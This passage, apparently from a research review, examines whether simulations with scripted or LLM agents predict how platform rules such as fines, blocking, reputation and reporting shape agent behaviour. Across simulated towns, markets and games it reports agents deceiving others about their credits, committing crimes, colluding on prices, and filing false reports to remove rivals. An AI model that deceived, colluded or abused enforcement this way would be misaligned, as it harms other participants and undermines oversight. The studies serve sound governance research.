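| Mixture | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town had a stable government but little disagreement, with 98% of its 332 votes in favour. All the agents in the Grok town died within four days. The GPT-5 mini town had almost no crime, but nobody voted, and it lasted only seven days because, according to Angelo, the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival.

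With the same rules, changing the model changed the outcome from a full population to none. This is the opposite of the double auction, where students and random number generators produced nearly the same efficiency. The difference between models is strong evidence against assuming that a rule tested on one model will have the same result with another. But the choice of model doesn't always matter so much. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, reviewing earlier work for their own simulated town, CoordX World, describe a test of 15 models in three shared-resource scenarios. Of the 45 combinations of model and scenario, 43 ended in collapse.

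Emergence World also shows that results depend heavily on what a researcher counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless others sent some, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deceptions and then checked the flags against the town's records. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town. Some of the flagged statements in both the mixed town and the Gemini town were truthful reports of another agent's crime, so a rule that fined agents for flagged statements would have punished honest witnesses.

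The main weakness is that the published results describe only one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran every version several times and found the same general pattern, but the main text doesn't say how many runs there were or how much the results varied. The difference between no crimes and 683 is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 183 and 237 could easily be. Akkil and colleagues also used cheaper variants of the models, and they caution that the vendors' best models might behave differently.

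The experiment also didn't test a governance intervention, because the rules imposed from outside were the same in every town. Measuring the effect of an automatic fine for theft, for example, would require running each town with and without the fine.

### A shared resource with scripted and LLM agents

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* comes closer to such a test. Its 20 agents build up industry and weapons, attack their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. The researchers ran the game with GPT-5 mini and with scripted agents that had fixed preferences for production and attack.

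Some of the conditions given to the LLM agents resemble rules that a platform might introduce. When agents could announce their next attack, the share of runs ending in extinction fell from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. A simple reputation system, which showed agents how truthful their neighbours had been, reduced extinctions from 13% of runs to none while hardly changing the number of attacks. Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained had a less welcome effect. When it was plentiful, they used more of it, and the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57%. (The paper's abstract claims that this information reduced depletion, which contradicts the detailed results.)

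The scripted agents could not respond to announcements or reputations. The researchers instead generated scripted populations with random preferences and selected the 1% that best matched each LLM experiment. These populations reproduced the general course of resource use and attacks, but not the effects of changing the conditions.

It is unsurprising that some scripts matched, since the researchers chose the best ones afterwards. The scripts' failure to capture the effects of new conditions is more informative, because it is an experimental case of the problem in the audit example. Zhang and colleagues found closer agreement when they reran classic models, but they did not change the rules.

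The evidence is still limited because it comes from one model and a five-day workshop, and the test of telling agents about the biosphere had five runs per condition. The prompt also misled the LLM agents into believing that they could restore the biosphere. A script that accounted for reputation might have predicted the reputation system's effect better.

### Why the right model can still give the wrong answer

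An operator may know which model the deployed agents use but not their prompts, which other companies often write. In the sustainability game, telling agents that they were allowed to lie raised the share of false announcements from 44% to 65%. A rule based on announcements could therefore work better or worse on the deployed agents than on the simulated ones if their prompts differ by a single instruction.

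The tools and memory given to LLM agents limit what a simulation can show. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) had LLM agents run the four companies in a supply chain and prohibited secret payments between them. A keyword search detected no proposals for such payments, but the agents had no tool for sending money, so the experiment could not show whether they would have paid. Each decision was also a separate request to the model, which included the last six periods of results but none of the agent's earlier reasoning. A deployed agent that remembers more might learn from penalties that these agents would soon no longer see.

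Even if the simulation matches all of this today, the model may change. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested Llama models with altered alignment training and found that their cooperation levels differed systematically from the originals'. An ordinary update might change behaviour less, but an operator can't know that without repeating the test. Companies also retire old models, which can make it impossible to repeat the test exactly.

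Agents may also behave differently when they share a town with agents that run on other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the Grok town, but only 0.4% of Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of the surrounding agents restrained them. That is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and large differences can arise between agents with the same model in the same town. Its three Gemini agents, for example, committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes. The evidence that surrounding agents can lead others to commit crimes is even weaker. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions.

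A short or small test can miss problems that develop only over time or in large groups. Someone who tracked only the crime count in the GPT-5 mini town for a few days would have thought the town a success. Lee and colleagues argue that a population of AI agents counts as a society only if the agents have their own objectives, common rules, autonomy, and enough lasting contact in a large enough group to produce patterns that can't be explained by any individual agent. They think no existing system meets all four conditions. On that view, even an accurate simulation of ten agents is a poor guide to a platform with ten thousand.

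### Variation between identical runs

Amar's supply chain experiment shows how unstable results can be even when nothing has changed. Amar ran the same games twice with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, using the same prompts and customer demand. The experiment measured how much each company amplified changes in customer demand by dividing the variance of its orders by the variance of demand. The table gives the supplier's results in games where a fire stopped its production for three periods.

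| Demand seed | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The model's random choices produced these differences, and the chain magnified them because a small change in an early order affects every company further up. Amar would have drawn different conclusions from the two rounds. In the first, the factory's amplification was slightly lower with the fire (59.5) than without it (63.6), although some of the model's responses had failed in the games without a fire. In the second, the fire appeared to multiply the amplification by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4.

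A researcher can reduce this problem by running more games. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when results have a standard deviation of σ takes about

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

runs in each condition. The factory's second-round results had an average of 99.4 and a standard deviation of 42. Detecting a rule that reduced this average by a quarter would take about 46 runs with the rule and 46 without it. This is only a rough guide, since the standard deviation comes from three games, but Amar's three seeds were clearly too few.

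Turning down the model's randomness setting does not fully remove variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and that variation persisted at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. The agents in those tests worked on separate tasks, and interaction between agents could make the differences larger.

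### What scripted simulations still do better

Scripted agents make it cheap to test many versions of a rule. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation with 100 LLM agents, each interacting ten times in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000 with the cheapest model or $100,000 with GPT-4.1. Their review gives $500,000 for GPT-4.1, which looks like an arithmetic error. These estimates assume prompts of only 100 tokens, or word fragments, while Amar's prompts had about 1,000. But Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar, so cost doesn't justify doing too few runs of a small simulation.

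Scripted simulations are also repeatable. With the same seed, they can make the same random draws with and without a rule, so the researcher can trace any difference to the rule. In SWARM's harm-charge sweep, this repeatability let the researcher see that every interaction stayed the same. LLM agents don't allow such an exact comparison, and they can also fail to produce a usable answer, as one model did in 22 of 288 requests in Amar's first round. The program treated each failure as an order for nothing and recorded it as a rule violation. Amar later separated technical failures from violations so that they wouldn't be mistaken for misconduct.

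Scripts also make it easier to find the cause of a result, even in a study of language models. Amar included two scripted policies for comparison. When there was no fire and every company ordered what its customer had ordered, none of them amplified demand, so the delays in the chain didn't cause the swings by themselves. A standard restocking formula amplified demand about 41 times at the supplier, so large swings don't require a language model. At the retailer, all three language models amplified demand more than this formula did, two of them by a wide margin. Those two ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of decisions and then bought in large batches, which may explain why they amplified demand so much. The game gave them no discount for buying in large batches.

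## Do LLM agents respond to penalties and rewards?

Models of switching, equilibrium and reinforcement learning all assume that agents move towards options with higher payoffs. If LLM agents ignored fines and rewards, the Lucas critique would apply less to them, and a script with unchanged behaviour would be a fair model of how they react to a new fine. Results from recent experiments seem at first to conflict on whether LLM agents respond to these incentives.

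### Blocking and punishing crime in CoordX World

The best evidence of indifference comes from CoordX World, a simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues modelled on Emergence World and described in November 2026. Its ten agents all ran on the same Grok model and took one turn per simulated hour for two or three days. Each had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers ran the town 79 times in four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

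The studies test the CoordX protocol, a system of shared, signed records. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol and all three designed the language for its rules, so they have a stake in showing that blocking and shared records work. To limit the effect of that stake, they published every run and the code.

When the software blocked the four crime tools, no crimes took place in any of eight runs, although the agents made 124 attempts. The block is mechanical, so this result doesn't depend on how agents respond to it. Limits on the number of crimes also held, but in one run the agents reached their limit on intimidation and switched to punching.

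The second study compared blocking with punishment. Agents now earned 80 points of Influence for a punch or an act of intimidation, and Influence raised their pay for work. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and the offender was sanctioned if the report was proven. In one version, the chance that a report was proven came from Australian police statistics (49% for intimidation). In the other, the signed record proved every true report. The table gives totals over five runs. Anchor is one of the ten agents.

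| Condition | All crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher with sanctions than without them. That could be chance, because crimes ranged from 2 to 123 across individual runs in which proof was certain. The study was also a poor test of punishment. Few victims walked to the police station, so only 17 of the 267 crimes and 11 of the 260 led to a sanction.

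In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. This time, agents committed somewhat fewer crimes when proof was certain than when it was uncertain (118 against 154), with fewer in four of the five pairs of runs. But the sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile tells it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

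The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In one condition, Anchor's organisation ran the platform and cheated, following the researchers' script. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others. All 55 false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents, while none of the agents' 42 genuine complaints succeeded. When each organisation checked the records itself, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions.

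Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the victims to stop complaining or to hit back, but they did neither. Agents in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes they suffered rose from 11 to 21. Agents that learned from results would presumably have complained less. But their prompt said throughout that a reported crime "is proven from the record", which was false under the cheating host, and they seem to have trusted the prompt over their own experience. Their failure to hit back is less informative, because the platform still blocked them from using the crime tools and the prompt said so.

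### Whether crime still paid

It would be easy to conclude that sanctions don't work on LLM agents. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues also made a rough estimate of what intimidation was worth in the third study. It gained 80 points, and a proven report cost 210. The average cost of a crime was therefore

penalty × share of crimes reported × share of reports proven

which is 210 × 0.33 × 1 = 69 with certain proof and 210 × 0.33 × 0.486 = 34 with uncertain proof. Either way, an agent that wanted Influence did better by offending. In the second study, where reports were rare, the average cost was only about 9 to 13 points.

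An agent that followed payoffs would therefore also have persisted, as Anchor did. With certain proof, intimidation would have stopped being worthwhile if agents had reported 38% of crimes instead of 33%, or if the penalty had been about 242 points. With uncertain proof, the penalty would have needed to be about 500 points. A penalty below the break-even point gives a payoff-following agent no reason to stop, as in the inspection game with a fixed audit rate.

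Anchor behaved as a calculating agent would, but this does not prove that it calculated. In six runs of the second study, Influence had no effect on anything else in the town. Compared with the matching runs, crime fell in three of these and rose in the other three. If the agents had offended mainly for what Influence could buy, crime should have fallen more consistently. But Anchor attempted only 36 crimes when the software blocked them, compared with the 152 it committed when nothing stopped it, which suggests that it responded to whether crime worked. The evidence is inconsistent, though, because in the first study Anchor attempted 73 blocked crimes, about twice as many as all the agents together committed without enforcement.

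The behavior of the other nine agents is harder to explain by calculation. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 to 18 when proof was uncertain and to 9 when it was certain, although the average penalty was far below the gain. They may have responded more to the announcement of the penalty than to its size. Depending on the condition, the agents read in their prompts that a reported crime "may be proven" or is "always proven", and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

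### Fines on firms that divide a market

A better test would use a penalty larger than the gain and agents whose goal is to gain what the penalty takes away. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with two LLM agents running rival firms. Both firms make the same two products. One product costs a firm 40 a unit to make and the other costs 50, and which one is cheaper differs between the firms. In each round, both firms choose how much to produce, and the price of a product falls as its total output rises. The prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit.

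In an earlier experiment with the same game, language models learned to divide the market without communicating. Each made mostly its cheaper product and left the other to its rival, and this kept prices high. Under that experiment's demand formula (price equals 100 minus half of total output), a firm earns about 1,444 a round when both compete. It can earn 1,800, about 356 more, if each firm makes only its cheaper product.

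Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers enforcement, S is the expected loss if it does, and Δπ is the gain from collusion, here 356. In their system, a program watches the firms' output and first issues a warning. It then imposes fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and may finally suspend a firm. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which outweighs the gain if it falls in more than 56% of rounds. A 100% fine needs to fall in only about 20% of them.

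They compared this system to having no governance and to a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and ran each condition 90 times. The collusion score runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Written ban | Fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

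Fines and suspensions lowered the average score in all six combinations of models. The ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

The firms must have changed what they produced, because a fine by itself doesn't alter output and there were only 12 suspensions in the 90 runs. If the firms had been scripted to divide the market, the fines would have done little except reduce their profits, like the harm charge in SWARM.

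Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the system they tested and chose its settings through pilot runs, so their result shows only what well-tuned penalties can do. Their collusion score also measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's sales are, and the same kinds of measures trigger the fines. Firms could therefore lower the score without competing much harder on price.

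It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines themselves. Every round, the prompt included a notice of the firm's current status and how to recover it, including the advice to diversify across products. A model might have followed this advice even without a fine. The written ban also prohibited specialisation and achieved little, which suggests that the fines mattered, but unlike the notices, its text did not change with the firm's behaviour. Sending the same notices without deducting any money would separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

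### Penalties that the agents control

In both of these experiments, the agents could not leave the system that penalized them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose whether to live under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could contribute some of them to a common project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore gains by keeping its tokens, although everyone earns more if everyone contributes.

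Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one. The table shows some of the models. The human figures come from an earlier experiment, and the share of people choosing sanctions is from its final rounds.

| Players | Chose sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) |
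|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 43% | 9.3 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 100% | 11.1 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free riders. The pattern is clear for o1-mini, which often cited its own payoff to justify its choice. Contributing nothing is the best response outside the sanctioning group, but it left everyone poor. o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o. The evidence for reasoning models in general is weaker, because o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group when set to medium reasoning effort, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

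High contributions may also have had causes other than punishment, since the GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone. Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so the experiment measured what the models do by default. Still, o1-mini's behavior suggests that an operator's voluntary system of sanctions may fail to attract the agents that most need it.

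*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a more direct failure. In a similar game with four players, the option to punish raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but it lowered those of LLM agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. At several sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, however, the agents that contributed more also received more punishment. An agent that responded to its payoffs would also have contributed less in that situation, so the failure may be due as much to how the agents punished as to how they responded to punishment.

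### Which mechanisms make cooperation pay

Agents can also respond well to one incentive and poorly to another, even when both make cooperation worthwhile in theory. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where individual and common interests conflict, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is what the agents earn if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they earn if everyone does.

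| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for the agents | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts are the closest of these to a fine. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5, both end up with 1.5. The payment exceeds the gain from defecting, so an agent now earns more by cooperating whether its partner cooperates (2 rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1). The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

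For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics to the mix of models, and no individual agent learned anything. If a platform's users switch to the models that earn more, its population of agents can adapt to a rule even when every agent behaves as before. The invariance assumption would then fail because the mix of agents had changed.

Cooperation in repeated games hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round to 70%, 80% or 90%. This is consistent with agents that respond to payoffs. If a partner stops cooperating for good after one defection, an agent maximizing its total payoff would behave the same way at all three settings. With a chance δ of another round, cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) in total and defecting earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is 50% or more. A test below 50% would better show whether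 the agents respond to payoffs.

The reputation results are harder to explain as agents calculating their payoffs. Agents cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation was then less valuable. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while the other models scored between 0.58 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then picked one at random to "stay unpredictable".

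### Penalties described in words

Language models can respond strongly to a penalty described only in a prompt. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model profiles of 10,000 people and asked what each would most likely do when tempted to steal a luxury bag, hit someone with a bottle in a bar or sell sex. The prompt described one of six levels of punishment, from no legal consequences to many years in prison. Simulated crime rose sharply when there were no legal consequences. No simulated person committed any of the crimes at the fourth level (one or two years in prison for theft) or above.

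This is a prediction about people, and it is probably exaggerated, since people do steal even where theft can lead to prison. The model received no payoff and made a single choice for each person, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an agent would behave after paying a fine.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues let agents experience the consequences. A company and three workers, all run by a DeepSeek model, interacted over four simulated months. When a new law penalised one way of exploiting the workers, the company reassessed the risk and turned to practices the law didn't cover. The workers adapted too, spending more of their turns working normally (19 on average, compared with 14.2) when a lawsuit cost them a fee and counted as absence from work.

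They also sued less when the courts were corrupt. With a 70% chance that any ruling or law in their favour would be overturned, they filed 3.7 lawsuits per run, down from 7. The victims in CoordX World, by contrast, complained more when their complaints failed. The two experiments used different models and ran for different lengths of time, and with six runs per condition, the estimated difference in lawsuits is not very precise. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat the CoordX result as a general fact about LLM agents.

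### When agents respond

Whether an agent responds to penalties probably depends most on the goal in its prompt. The firms were told to maximise profit, and the fines reduced their profit. Anchor was told to create conflict, and its sanctions took away Influence, which its profile may have given it little reason to value. A penalty can deter an agent only if it takes away something that matters to the agent's goal. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) treats the choice of an agent's role, and how its payoffs are written, as governance decisions. An operator that doesn't write the agents' prompts may not know which agents its fines will deter.

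Agents also respond more reliably when the prompt shows them how a penalty applies to them. The firms saw their own status and penalty rate in every round. In CoordX World, announcing that proof was certain may have been enough to reduce crime among the nine less aggressive agents. But the cheating host shows that relying on announcements is dangerous, because agents that believe the prompt may not notice when enforcement has stopped working.

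The effect of a penalty's size is less well understood. In the clearest successes, the market fines and the contracts, the penalty could exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Most of the apparent failures either left the gain intact or punished the wrong agents. Between these extremes, agents may not respond gradually. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preregistered test for a range in which populations of LLM agents respond smoothly to incentives and controls. The test found no such range. In earlier tests with small models, the populations had either gone straight to the limit of the measurable range or not responded at all. If this is typical, an operator can't estimate the effect of a large fine by extrapolating from small ones, and the smooth logit rule is a poor guide.

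The model matters too, but no study here isolates its effect on deterrence. CoordX World used only Grok, so it can't show whether another model with Anchor's profile would have stopped. The fines on firms worked for every combination of models, which is the best evidence that more than one model responds to penalties.

### How to separate indifference from calculation

An experiment could settle much of this by varying the penalty on both sides of the break-even point. In CoordX World, the software could detect and punish a third of all crimes at random, so that the result would not depend on whether victims report them. A crime would still earn the offender 80 points. Every prompt would state the gain, the chance of detection and the penalty, and the prompts would differ only in the size of the penalty.

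| Penalty | Average cost per crime | A calculating agent | An indifferent agent | An agent that reacts to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | offends | offends | offends |
| 120 | 40 | offends | offends | offends less |
| 210 | 70 | offends | offends | offends less |
| 300 | 100 | stops | offends | offends less |
| 600 | 200 | stops | offends | offends less |

One test would have Anchor play once with its present profile and once with a profile whose goal is to collect as much Influence as possible. If a 300-point penalty stops it only with the second profile, its present goal explains its persistence. If it continues with both, the model does not respond to payoffs even when they match its goal. Two further conditions would separate the effect of announcing a penalty from the effect of losing points. One would announce the 300-point penalty but never deduct it, and the other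 would deduct it without an announcement.

Such an experiment needs many more than the five runs per condition in the original studies. In the third study, the runs with certain proof averaged 24 crimes, with a standard deviation of about 15. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, detecting a drop by half takes about 25 runs per condition. Testing five penalties with two profiles makes ten conditions, or 250 runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues set spending limits of up to $14 per run in that study, and at that limit the 250 runs would cost at most $3,500.

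## Do adaptive agents find strategies that no script contained?

The penalty experiment just described classifies agents as either offending or stopping. An agent might do something that fits neither category, such as filing false reports against the agents that report it.

A simulation makes a choice error when deployed agents use a strategy from its menu, but not the one it assumed. It makes a menu error when they use a strategy that the menu lacks. Write X for the menu and S for everything that deployed agents could do under the rule g. Let s₀ be the scripted behaviour, s_X what agents settle on when they choose from X, and s_S what they settle on when they choose from S. A scripted simulation is then wrong by

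Y(g, s_S) − Y(g, s₀) = [Y(g, s_X) − Y(g, s₀)] + [Y(g, s_S) − Y(g, s_X)]

The first bracket is the choice error and the second is the menu error. Recomputing the agents' choices under the new rule replaces s₀ with s_X, which removes the choice error. The menu error remains, because a calculation can't select an option it doesn't contain. In the earlier example of agents that polish their labels, a harm charge of 1 gave a choice error of −0.24 and a menu error of +0.29, so the two nearly cancelled.

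Wellman and colleagues distinguish the restricted game, which includes only the strategies on the menu, from the base game, which includes every strategy the simulation permits. Adding strategies to the menu step by step brings the analysis closer to the base game, but even the base game contains only the actions that a programmer included. A new rule can also make new strategies possible. For example, if a platform lets agents report one another, they can make false reports, which no menu written for the old rules would include.

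### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

The best-known example of agents finding an unscripted strategy comes from pricing. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated two sellers that set their prices by Q-learning. In every period, each seller chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the period before. A strategy sets a price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each seller had 15²²⁵ possible strategies. The sellers could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet their prices settled well above the competitive level.

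Researchers measure this with a collusion index:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

In this market, the product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.925. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. The average index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

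Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting, as members of a cartel might. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern but doubt that explanation. When they forced a seller to raise its price instead, the rival still cut its own in 94% of pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, the sellers' strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so the return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment.

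The high prices also depended on which sellers were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired sellers from separate runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Adding trained agents to a menu of strategies may therefore fail to capture such behaviour. A payoff table pairs every strategy with every other, so one built from separately trained sellers would mostly record low prices, even if sellers that learned together on a platform could reach high ones.

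An equilibrium calculation would have missed these outcomes as well. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. The average seller would have raised its profit by 17.5% by playing the best strategy against its partner. A price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs, and the sellers stopped experimenting before they found a more profitable strategy. An analyst who searched all 15²²⁵ strategies for equilibria would therefore have rejected nearly every outcome that the learners reached. To predict these outcomes, a researcher has to simulate the learning as well as include every strategy.

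It is unclear how far these results extend to real markets. The index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when the number of possible prices rose from 15 to 200 with the same amount of training. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier work in which algorithms that learned only from the prices they charged could keep prices close to monopoly levels, while algorithms priced competitively if they also estimated what other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, cites a finding that Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough, and reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs.

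*Learning to Charge More* cites a field study in which petrol stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that competition weakened, since a station without local rivals has nobody to collude with, but we can't tell from prices alone what the software had learned.

Language models can also reach high prices, as the LLM firms in the previous section did when they divided a market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 sellers priced above the competitive level although their prompts asked only for long-run profit. When the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into a seller's written plans, its prices rose. Garra repeated the basic experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Sellers whose prompt warned against undermining profitability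 had an average index of 0.57, while those whose prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more averaged −0.17, slightly below the competitive level.

With the first prompt, a written warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the index to 0.24, and a penalty on high prices lowered it to 0.08. The sellers saw their reduced profits but not the penalty formula. Garra ran each condition seven times with one model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but changing a few words was enough to determine whether high prices appeared.

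### One platform rule, different learners

An online marketplace can respond to high prices by showing shoppers only the cheapest product. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested this rule on Q-learning sellers in a market much like Calvano's. Shoppers lose some variety under the rule, so they benefit only if prices fall far enough. When the platform displays n products at price p, consumer surplus in this market is

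μ × ln(n × e^((2 − p)/μ) + 1)

where μ measures how much the products differ. The table shows how consumer surplus changes when every shopper sees one product instead of two. The first two columns of figures follow from the formula, and the last gives the experimental result.

| Products | Sellers keep their prices | Sellers compete afresh each period | Q-learning sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite different (μ = 1/4) | −28% | +40% | −7% |
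| Close substitutes (μ = 1/20) | −12% | +7% | +35% |

If sellers keep charging the same prices, the rule harms shoppers in both markets, because it removes a product and changes nothing else. If sellers compete as one-period theory predicts, prices fall to cost and shoppers gain in both markets. With learning sellers, shoppers lost in one market and gained in the other.

The direction of the effect also depended on how the sellers learned. Johnson and colleagues varied how much weight sellers gave to recent profits and how quickly they stopped experimenting. They ran each of 10,000 combinations 1,000 times, applying the rule to 70% of shoppers. The rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of combinations when the products were quite different and in 83% when they were close substitutes. A platform can see its sellers' prices but usually can't see these settings in their software.

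A second rule did better by letting a seller that won the display slot with a low price keep it in later periods, as long as it didn't raise its price and no rival undercut it by more than a set margin. This made it harder for rivals to punish a seller for cutting its price. The rule raised consumer surplus in 68% of combinations with quite different products and in 80% with close substitutes. With three sellers of quite different products, it helped in 98% of combinations, while the simpler rule helped in none.

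Even so, increasing the better rule's margin beyond a certain size reduced the gains, although theory predicted that a larger margin would do no harm. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when the margin is large, a seller's profit does not change with its price over a wide range, so the seller has little to learn from. Sellers that could see who held the slot learned to set lower prices. When products were quite different, consumer surplus rose by at most 50% with these sellers and 25% with the others. In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) still conclude that a platform may need rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally.

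Some researchers use software to search for the platform's rule. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a method that trains two Q-learning sellers for every display rule it considers, so it evaluates each rule with sellers that have adapted to it. The chosen rule may still work well only with sellers that learn that way.

Giving sellers more actions can also change the conclusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' algorithms set prices and bid for adverts, and average prices could be lower when many sellers used algorithms. A simulation with prices alone, such as Calvano's, would suggest higher prices.

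### Agents that turned enforcement on their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied a rule that gave LLM agents a new action, reporting other agents for breaking norms such as a ban on deceptive claims. They simulated marketers competing for attention, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. In the simplest version of the rule, any report removed the agent it named. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to these tasks.

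These misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the others. The misaligned marketers and chatbots also filed false reports that removed competitors, though nobody had trained or instructed them to do this. Because of the false reports, the rule removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. A simulation whose agents could break the norms but always reported honestly would not have shown this problem.

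In the fishery, the same misaligned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketer gains when any competitor is removed, while a fishing company gains most when the companies removed are those that overfish.

The researchers then compared five designs in 12 settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of badly behaved agent. These included the agents with misaligned training and agents prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system. A design scores 1 if it is no better than random removal at removing the right agents, and higher scores are better.

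| Design | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| A report that fails the check removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
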